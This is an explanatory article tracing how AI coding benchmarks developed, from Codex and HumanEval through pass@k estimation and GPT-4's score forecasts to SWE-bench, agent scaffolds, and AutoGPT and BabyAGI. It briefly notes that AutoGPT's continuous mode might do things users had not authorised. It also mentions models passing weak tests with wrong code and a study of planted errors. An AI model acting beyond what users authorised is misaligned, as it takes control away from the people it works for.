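# How the evaluation of AI coding agents developed, from Codex and AutoGPT to SWE-bench

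## Code benchmarks, agents and the terms used to score them

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems that write software. The first widely used benchmarks required very little code. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require one short function. By the spring of 2023, programs such as AutoGPT were running language models in loops, in which the model chose an action, received the result and chose again without human input between steps. The standard coding benchmarks still required only single functions. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, was the first widely adopted benchmark for fixing real problems in whole software projects.

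How long did a new kind of ability exist before anyone could measure it, and how good was the measurement when it came? The answers matter because people use benchmark results to decide which systems to deploy and to inform policy and regulation, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as integers. Software converts the prompt (the text given to the model) into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A program is also text, so the same process can produce one, but it doesn't run the program or check that it works.

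The model also does not stop by itself at the end of a function, but goes on to write further functions and statements. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore cut off the output at the first sign that the model had begun something else.

### One bug, from report to repair

Suppose that some volunteers maintain a free program for sharing household expenses. Its repository is the complete set of the project's files, with the history of changes to them; GitHub, the website that hosts many such projects, suggests picturing it as the project's folder. One function in the repository splits a bill, counted in whole cents, into equal shares:

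```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people
```

The double slash divides and discards the remainder. Three people who share a bill of 1,000 cents owe 333 each, and one cent is left over. A user who has never heard of `split_bill` notices that her monthly statement doesn't add up. She files an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request: "Statement is a cent short for our flat of three."

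A volunteer traces the fault and writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add:

```diff
-    return [total // people] * people
+    share, extra = divmod(total, people)
+    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (people - extra)
```

The new lines work out how many cents are left over and charge one each to the first people on the list, so that the shares become 334, 333 and 333. The volunteer submits this as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers may merge into the repository or turn down. With it comes a unit test, a short program that checks whether a piece of code behaves as required:

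```python
def test_shares_add_up():
    assert sum(split_bill(1000, 3)) == 1000
```

The test fails on the old code, where the shares add up to 999, and passes on the new code, so it is a fail-to-pass test. The project also has an older test, which checks that 900 cents split among three people gives 300 each. It passes both before and after the repair, so it is a pass-to-pass test. Such tests catch a fix that breaks something else.

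The volunteers have unintentionally produced everything a benchmark needs. The issue can serve as the task, the tests as the grader, and the volunteer's patch as the reference solution, or gold patch. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real pull requests in this way.

### The same need as a function and as a repository

A benchmark builder could put the bill-splitting problem to a model in a much smaller form:

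```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    """Split a total in cents into whole-cent shares that add up to it.
    The first people on the list pay any leftover cents.
    >>> split_bill(1000, 3)
    [334, 333, 333]
    """
```

The prompt already contains the function's name, the rule about the odd cent and a worked example, so the model only has to continue it with a working function body. HumanEval's problems follow this format.

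In the repository form, the model gets the user's complaint and the whole project. The projects in SWE-bench average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The average gold patch adds or removes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, or about one line for every 13,000 in the project.

The first job is to find the code that needs changing. The complaint mentions a monthly statement, but the file that prints statements contains no error. Early models were poor at this kind of search. Jimenez and colleagues gave them the files that the real fix had changed, then the same files cut down to the lines around the fix. GPT-4's score rose from 1.3% with the full files to 3.4% with the shortened ones.

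Then someone has to run the program to reproduce the missing cent and read any error messages. Other code may need to change too, such as a statement page that assumes everyone owes the same amount. Checking the result also matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of attempts at repository tasks by three recent models and found that running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success. This correlation may simply reflect that attempts already going well are more likely to reach the testing stage.

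Last, the system has to stop at the right time. In the same attempts, the typical failed run generated 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. Tests of single functions measure none of this, because they specify where to write the code and the task ends when the function is written.

### The agent loop

To run a program or open a file, a language model needs other software around it. That software is the scaffold: it supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. (Many authors say "harness" for the same thing.) An agent is a language model that a scaffold runs in a loop. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out the general design in an early report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities:

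1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states the goal and the kinds of action available, such as running a command.
2. The model writes text that names its next action, often after some reasoning.
3. The scaffold reads the action out of that text and executes it, usually on a virtual machine.
4. The scaffold adds the action and its outcome to the end of the prompt.
5. The longer prompt goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

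With the expense program, an agent might search the files for the word "statement", run the program for three flatmates and get 999, trace the sum back to `split_bill`, edit it and run the tests, with each step taking one turn of the loop.

The run ends when the model returns an answer or when the scaffold detects that the model is making no progress, for instance because it repeats the same step. Evaluators also set limits. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed when time ran out.

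The model retains nothing from earlier turns except what the scaffold puts in the prompt, and the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, and a long run can fill it. When that happened, the simplest of METR's 2023 scaffolds dropped the earliest actions. OpenAI's current coding agent, named Codex after the 2021 model, replaces the history with a shorter version once the history passes a set length, as Bolin explains. These choices can determine whether an error message from twenty steps ago is still in the prompt when it becomes relevant.

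### What a score belongs to

The usual score for repository tasks is the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which all required tests pass after the system's change. For single functions, it is more often pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions passes its tests, averaged over the problems. Leaderboards tend to list either score next to a model's name, but a low score can come from the model, the scaffold, the task or the grading rule.

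An agent can fail the missing-cent task for several reasons. The model may fail to work out the remainder. The scaffold may cut off a long list of files just before the one that matters. The task may lack essential information, since the user's complaint doesn't specify who should pay the odd cent. The grader may accept only 334, 333 and 333, and so fail a good patch that charges the odd cent to the last person on the list. Graders can also pass bad patches. A patch that never adds more than one cent would pass both tests described above but still come up short on a bill of 1,001 cents.

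Real benchmarks have all of these problems. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs that had failed only because the agent had edited a file that the grading program also needed to change. After they fixed the grading program, no run failed for that reason.

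Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold contributes. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Their main example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 45.9% of its tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whereas six leading models in the standard scaffold all scored within 4.9 points of each other. They also ran a controlled experiment, and conclude from all their evidence that differences between scaffolds can substantially exceed differences between models. The research group Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the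 Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

Two other controlled experiments found smaller gaps than these. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, most of which were within the range of chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In the larger experiment, by Dan and colleagues, three models each attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success or failure, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between runs on the same task, which is a reason not to rely on any single attempt.

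Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. The models in the 642-task experiment solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so a better scaffold could add little. The weakest model, Inkling, was also the one whose score varied with the scaffold, by 7.5 points between its best and worst, and Epoch AI likewise finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. In the SWE-bench Pro comparison that Zhang and colleagues cite, a better scaffold could help far more because Claude Opus 4.5 solved only about half the tasks. The most likely explanation is that scaffolds matter most when the tasks are hard for the model, and in 2023 repository tasks were very hard for every model.

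A low score from that period may therefore understate what the underlying model could do. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results measured only the agents they had built and put no upper bound on the risk from the underlying model, because somebody else might build a better scaffold or train the model further. Benchmark operators can also get higher scores after changing their own setup. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled the scaffold, computing environment and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models, whose performance improved significantly, according to the notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

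### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also includes paraphrases, translations and later discussions of the tasks in its definition. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. Any benchmark built from public repositories risks contamination, because developers train their models on the same repositories.

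A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if the top scores are within the margin of error of each other and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues released in October 2026, the two best systems resolved 99.4% and 99.1% of the tasks, a difference of two tasks.

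## 2021 and 2022: Codex and tests of single functions

GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, could turn a short English description into a simple Python program, although nobody had trained it specifically to write code. So Chen and colleagues expected a model trained mostly on code to do much better. In May 2020 they collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They dropped files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 GB. On this data they trained the Codex models, which ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Starting from a model that had already learned English sped up the training but, to their surprise, did not improve the result. OpenAI published the work in July 2021, and descendants of these models powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

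### From matching text to running tests

Most researchers at the time graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words the two texts share. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* that this works badly for code, partly because two programs can use different names for their variables and functions and still do the same thing.

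The opposite problem is just as serious. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and the solution is a single line:

```python
return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

A model can get the answer wrong by changing only the plus to a minus sign, and it can get the answer right with quite different text, such as a four-line loop that builds the list step by step.

In 2021, OpenAI's Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the largest Codex model's answers and found that the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found that BLEU sometimes went down as correctness went up. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, found little correlation between BLEU and correctness.

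The alternative was to run the code against unit tests and count it as correct only if it passed them all. Researchers had already done this for narrower tasks, such as translating between programming languages. Chen and colleagues argued for also testing code written from English descriptions this way, mainly because human developers judge code in the same way. Running generated programs created a security problem, since nobody knows in advance what they will do. Chen and colleagues therefore built a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a harmful program could not reach the host computer or the network.

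### HumanEval

The prompt for each of HumanEval's 164 problems consists of a function signature (the line with the function's name and inputs) and a docstring (a description in English at the top of the function). Each problem also has a reference solution and a set of tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

The OpenAI team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where people post solutions to published exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Writing new problems lowered the risk of contamination, though the team acknowledged that it did not guarantee novelty.

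The problems are about as hard as easy programming interview questions, but their difficulty varies a lot. The largest Codex model had a 90% chance of solving the list problem above on a single try. Its chance was 17% for a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.5% for one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three.

### How pass@k works

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct function on one try and a wrong one on the next. A score therefore has to come with the number of tries the model gets, which is the k in pass@k.

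To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generated 200 samples per problem (n = 200), counted the number c that passed, and calculated what share of all possible groups of k samples would include at least one success. They did this because measuring pass@5, for example, from only five samples per problem gives just a yes or no for each problem, and the total can change a good deal from one run to the next.

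Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. There are C(n, k) possible groups of samples. The number of failed samples is n − c, so C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is then

```text
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. If fewer than k samples failed, every group includes a success and the estimate is 1.

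Suppose a model produces 10 samples for a problem, 3 of them pass, and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

A simpler calculation underestimates the true value on average. It takes the observed success rate of 0.3 and treats the five tries as independent, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. This amounts to putting each sample back after drawing it, so the same failed sample can turn up several times in a group of five. Chen and colleagues found that some of the error remains even when n is more than five times k. The size of the error also depends on n, so a laboratory could improve its model's score just by drawing more samples.

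Their own formula has no such bias. Let p be the true chance that a single sample passes. The k samples in any group are independent, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of groups in which every sample failed. Since this chance is the same for every group, the expected value of the share is also (1 − p)ᵏ, even though the groups overlap. The estimate is one minus this share, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the definition of pass@k for one problem.

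### What Codex scored

GPT-3 solved none of the problems. The table gives the results for Codex and for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models whose training data included about 8% code from GitHub.

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
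| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Chen and colleagues report a score of 70.2% for the largest Codex model with 100 samples in their abstract and 72.3% in their detailed results, without explaining the difference. GPT-J's single-sample score also differs slightly between the two (11.4% and 11.6%), so the numbers probably come from different sampling settings.

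The 300-million-parameter Codex did better than GPT-J, which was 20 times its size, so training on code mattered a great deal. A model's HumanEval score also depended partly on how closely its training resembled the test. Much of the Python on GitHub, such as scripts and configuration files, looks nothing like a HumanEval problem. To make Codex-S, the team trained Codex further on correct standalone functions, which they took from about 10,000 contest and interview problems and about 40,000 functions in open-source projects. They had Codex try each problem 100 times and discarded any it never solved as either ambiguous or too hard. The extra training raised the single-sample score by 9 points.

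Reaching the pass@100 scores in practice requires tests that can pick out the working sample, and a programmer who wants a suggestion usually has no tests yet. Without tests, when the team chose from Codex-S's 100 samples the one with the highest average probability per token, the model solved 44.5% of the problems.

Performance improved smoothly with model size. The test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts code it did not see in training, was proportional to (N / 59.2 million)^−0.13, where N is roughly the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore has a loss about 26% lower. The pass rates rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Researchers can use such a regular curve to forecast a large model's score from those of smaller models, as OpenAI later did for GPT-4 on part of HumanEval, but the forecast only covers the kind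 of task the curve is based on.

### Longer instructions and buggy surroundings

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of longer instructions. They wrote 13 building blocks, each pairing a one-line instruction for changing a piece of text with the line of code that carries it out. One converts the text to lowercase, another removes every third character, and another reverses the order of the words. The team could chain any number of blocks to make descriptions of any length, each with a known correct answer.

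The pass rate of the 12-billion-parameter Codex fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added block, a rate at which four extra blocks would reduce it by a factor of 16 to 81. Chen and colleagues noted that a human programmer who can implement a chain of two such blocks should, by contrast, be able to implement a chain of any length. Codex also mismatched operations and variables. When told to add 3 to one of four numbers, subtract 4 from each of two others and return the product of all four, it left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers.

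These tasks were artificial, and Codex had to write each answer in one pass without running any of it. An agent that ran its code after every step could catch a mistake before building on it, so its performance might not decline at the same rate. Still, the experiment was early evidence that a good score on short functions would not carry over to longer jobs, which HumanEval's average could not show.

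HumanEval's prompts were also unusually clean. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put three solved examples before each problem, and in some runs these examples contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code narrowed it only slightly. This matters for repository work because an agent fixing a bug has to read buggy code. The team also remarked that coding involves much more than writing functions from docstrings, such as finding and fixing bugs.

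### APPS, MBPP and AlphaCode

Other benchmarks of the period varied the difficulty, but their problem statements also contained everything the model needed. Hendrycks and colleagues released APPS in May 2021, two months before HumanEval. It has 10,000 problems from programming practice and contest sites. The descriptions average 293 words, and most of the problems require a whole short program. The best of the early models, GPT-Neo, fully solved 1.1% of the test problems, and GPT-3 solved 0.06%.

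Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, where it solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one sample. They then generated 1,000 samples per problem, ran them on the three worked examples in the problem statement and kept only those that got all three right. This filtering raised the share solved with a single sample to 22.8%, with no change to the model.

MBPP, which Austin and colleagues at Google released in August 2021, is closer to HumanEval in difficulty. It has 974 basic problems written by crowdworkers, and half of the reference solutions have five lines or fewer. The prompt includes the three tests that the code has to pass. Google's largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the problems in at least one of 80 tries, and the share solved rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. As with Codex, the model did poorly on problems that combined several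 requirements, often solving only one part. In a separate experiment, people gave the model short hints in English about what was wrong, and its success rate rose from 30% to 65% over four turns.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's system for solving contest problems, where the hard part is finding an efficient method. AlphaCode generated many programs per problem, sometimes a million or more, and ran them on the examples in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. It then ran the remaining programs on extra inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to a limit of ten. In simulations of ten recent Codeforces contests, whose problems were new when the contests took place, it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants, close to the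 median. AlphaCode wrote each program from scratch and filtered the programs only after they were finished. The model never saw error messages or used them to revise a program.

### Wrong answers that passed

Unit tests improve on BLEU only if the tests are good, and there were early signs that they weren't. One MBPP problem asked for a function to recognise Woodall numbers, a mathematical sequence. Only one of the three tests used a Woodall number, 383, and Google's model wrote a function that returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. Such blatant cases were rare, but when Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for a sample of 50 problems, they estimated that about 12% of the apparent solutions would fail them.

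In 2022, Li and colleagues on the AlphaCode team checked whether HumanEval's tests accepted wrong solutions. For each of 50 problems, they read one passing solution from one of their smaller models, and about 30% of these solutions were wrong. For APPS the share was 60%, even though APPS has far more tests per problem.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reported the most thorough check. Its tool, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution to get about 30 difficult inputs, then makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. A model's solution passes only if it gives the same output as the reference solution on every valid input. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem about 80-fold, to 764.

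One error they caught was in a function meant to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The code still passed HumanEval's tests because its output for their few inputs happened to be in the right order.

With the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The weaker original tests had inflated scores and also distorted comparisons between models. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

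GPT-4's drop means about 14% of its passing solutions were wrong, roughly half the share that Li and colleagues had found. The number of tries probably explains part of the difference, since each extra try gives a wrong program another chance to pass weak tests. GPT-4 had one try per problem, while Li and colleagues' model had 200. The EvalPlus results fit this explanation, because the largest relative drop for any model rose from 19.3% at pass@1 to 28.9% at pass@100.

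Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's own reference solutions. Ten had errors in their logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December because its author had left out a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests had exposed the mistake.

### When HumanEval saturated

HumanEval became the usual measure of coding ability despite these faults. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation*, call it the de facto standard and cite leaderboard scores from 3.6%, for a small Google model, to 95.1%, for a system that debugs its own code. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, puts the best model at 90.2% in May 2024 and 93.7% that October. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, scored 97.6% (all but four of the 164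 problems) at its high setting, according to a copy of the company's results table on Ecosyste.ms. *Web-Bench* (2025) lists a best score of 99.4% (all but one) as of April 2025 and describes HumanEval as saturated.

The gaps between developers narrowed over the same period. The *Technical Performance* chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 31.6 points on HumanEval at the end of 2023, and by 3.7 a year later. The benchmark's saturation can reasonably be dated to 2024, about three years after its release. HumanEval could still separate the leading models in the spring of 2023, so saturation does not explain why it was a poor test of the first agents.

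Researchers still use HumanEval to test small models. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) ran ten models with 0.27 to 27 billion parameters on all 164 problems to study how well teams of these models catch deliberately planted errors.

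## Spring 2023: GPT-4, AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that, before training finished, it had forecast some of the model's results on coding problems that each required a single function. At the end of the month, independent developers began publishing programs that ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it choose its own steps towards a goal. No standard coding benchmark tested programs of this kind.

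### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI developed its methods on much smaller models and tried to make the results change predictably with scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made this way.

One was of the final loss, or prediction error, on OpenAI's own internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The team trained smaller models by the same method, none of them with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), and fitted a curve to their losses:

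```text
L(C) = aC^b + c
```

Here C is the compute, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which of several reasonable lines a programmer will write next. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run started, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

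Loss says little about what a model can do for a user, so OpenAI also forecast the pass rate on HumanEval problems. This time the smaller models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

```text
−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)
```

The pass rate is the chance that a single sample passes a problem's tests. E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as its pass rates fall.

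To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose that on a group of equally hard problems, a model with 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute has a pass rate of 1.8% and a model with 1/1,000 has 13.5%. With natural logarithms, the left side is about 4 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, so a tenfold increase in compute halves it. GPT-4 is three more tenfold increases away, so the left side halves three more times to 0.25, which is a pass rate of 78%.

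OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and divided the other 149 into six buckets by difficulty, based on how the smaller models had done. It registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended, using only information from before training began. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest bucket and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

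OpenAI did not explain the miss. One possible reason is that the second formula has no equivalent of the constant c, so its predicted pass rates rise to 100%. HumanEval had some faulty problems, and even a few would keep actual pass rates below that.

### Why the method needed an existing test

If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given a large number of samples. Very hard problems would require too many samples. A model with a true pass rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI hypothesized that the formula also holds for the hardest problems but had no practical way to check.

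So the method can only forecast performance on a test that already exists and that small models sometimes pass. In March 2023 there was no widely used test of repairing whole repositories, and having one might not have helped. When Jimenez and colleagues tried GPT-4 on SWE-bench later that year, it resolved less than 2% of the tasks, even when given the complete files that needed changing. Models with a thousandth of its compute would presumably have solved almost none, leaving too few successes to fit a curve.

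Benchmark scores can be hard to forecast even when small models succeed. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log probability a model gave the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured the right answer's probability relative to the other listed options, the share of questions with a correlation that high dropped to 40%. The final score also depends on the probability of each wrong answer, which changes less regularly. HumanEval has no list of wrong answers, which may partly explain why OpenAI's forecast worked.

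### GPT-4's coding scores

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5 and 26.2% for Google's PaLM, the best model from another company in OpenAI's comparison. OpenAI found that about 25% of the benchmark had appeared in the training data, but GPT-4 scored 65.58% on the rest, so the contamination OpenAI detected made little difference. OpenAI checked for exact matches of short strings of characters, which would have missed paraphrased problems.

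OpenAI had tested the base model, before training it to follow instructions. This probably explains at least part of why Liu and colleagues later measured a much higher figure than OpenAI's.

GPT-4 was much weaker on harder problems. On the practice site LeetCode it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones, and its rating in Codeforces contests was below the 5th percentile. In all of these tests, the model had to write one function or one short program.

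### ReAct, the model for the loops

Researchers already knew the idea of running a language model in a loop. In *ReAct*, published in October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues had the model alternate between written thoughts and actions in such a loop. A thought adds to the text that the model reads before its next action, for example by recording which parts of a job are finished, but has no effect on the outside world.

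In most of their experiments, the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM and did no extra training. One test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and uses household objects by typing commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". With the best of six sets of examples, PaLM completed 71% of 134 games. When the researchers removed the thoughts from the examples, the best result was 45%. Another test was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. PaLM bought an item that met every requirement in 40% of 500 cases, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. Expert humans succeeded in 59.6% of cases.

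None of the experiments involved programming. The team also noticed that the model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop, a fault AutoGPT's users would complain about six months later.

Later work disputed the explanation for ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in tasks such as ALFWorld, the gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the test task, not from mixing thoughts with actions. It also reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. If this is right, AutoGPT would have lost much of the benefit, because it copied ReAct's format without supplying similar examples.

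### How AutoGPT worked

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* On 1 April he announced that it could write and run its own Python code, in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. One run went as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The goals in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) include "Increase net worth" and "Grow Twitter Account".
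2. The program adds fixed instructions. These list the available commands, such as searching Google, writing to a file, running a Python file or starting another agent. They also tell the model to expect no help from the user, and to save important information to files because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words.
3. GPT-4 replies in a set format with a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work, a summary for the user and one command.
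4. The program displays the reply and waits for the user to approve the command.
5. It executes the command and adds the result to the history. It also saves a record to longer-term memory, by default a file on the user's computer, and looks there for earlier records that seem relevant to the next step.
6. The cycle repeats until GPT-4 issues the command for "task complete" or the user stops the program.

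LangChain, which makes a software library for linking prompts together, published a version of AutoGPT with an example task of writing the day's weather report for San Francisco. In its first reply, the model wrote that it did not have the weather in its short-term memory, gave a plan to search for it and then write the report, and added under "criticism" that the information had to be accurate and up to date. *Decoding Auto-GPT* identifies this reply format as ReAct, although ReAct used a single free-form thought while AutoGPT used several labelled fields.

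AutoGPT was less autonomous than its reputation suggested. The *Auto-GPT* README called it one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously", but also told users to type "NEXT COMMAND" after every action. A "continuous mode" removed this check, but the README advised against using it and warned that the program might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised.

### How BabyAGI worked

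On 28 March, two days before AutoGPT appeared, Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm, used Twitter to share the design of what became BabyAGI. The repository followed on 3 April, according to AI Agent Hub's *BabyAGI* page. Nakajima told Kahn that he had wanted to automate the whole process of founding a company with GPT-4. A friend came up with the name, a play on AGI (artificial general intelligence).

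AutoGPT left it to the model to restate its plan in each reply. BabyAGI instead kept a list of tasks outside the model. The script had only 105 lines of code, and its main loop can be reduced to this outline:

```python
while True:
    task = tasks.pop(0)
    result = execute(objective, task, related_results)
    store(task, result)
    tasks += create_tasks(objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks = prioritise(objective, tasks)
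```

The user supplies the objective and the first task. The program takes the task at the top of the list and sends it to an OpenAI model, along with the objective and any related results from earlier tasks. It stores the answer in Pinecone, a database that can search for text with a similar meaning. It then prompts the model a second time for new tasks that follow from the result, and a third time to put the list in order. Nakajima described the arrangement to Fast Company Middle East as two ChatGPTs, one managing the tasks and the other doing them.

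The original BabyAGI did not execute its responses, as Kahn points out. If the objective was a seven-day meal plan and one task was to research healthy meals, it could not do the research. It stored whatever the model wrote about healthy meals as the result and moved on. Nothing from outside the model could show that a result was wrong. This first version was therefore hardly an agent, but other developers, including a team at LangChain, soon made versions that could act on the internet.

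### Popularity and first reports

AutoGPT became the top trending repository on GitHub soon after its release. By 15 April, Kahn was using "AutoGPTs" as the name for a category of programs. In October, the company behind AutoGPT raised $12 million. An undated listing, E2B's *Experimental attempt to make GPT4 fully autonomous*, gives AutoGPT more than 140,000 stars on GitHub, and BabyAGI had about 22,300 in May 2026. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they measure interest in the programs rather than how many people got useful work out of them.

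Some early users reported success in using the programs to research products, prepare for podcasts and find sales leads, and several said that versions of AutoGPT had written, tested and debugged software for them. Such reports were hard to check. Joshua Browder, the head of the consumer-rights company DoNotPay, said in late April that AutoGPT had negotiated a $100 credit and a 20% discount from the cable company Comcast, but New Atlas' *The insane promise* suggested that Browder's own app had done most of the work. People also had little reason to post their failed runs, so nobody could tell how often the programs succeeded.

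Journalists who tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI were mostly disappointed. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware spent part of April with both programs and found no practical task that either did well. Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that BabyAGI could do little beyond making lists, and that users got working code from it only after a lot of trial and error.

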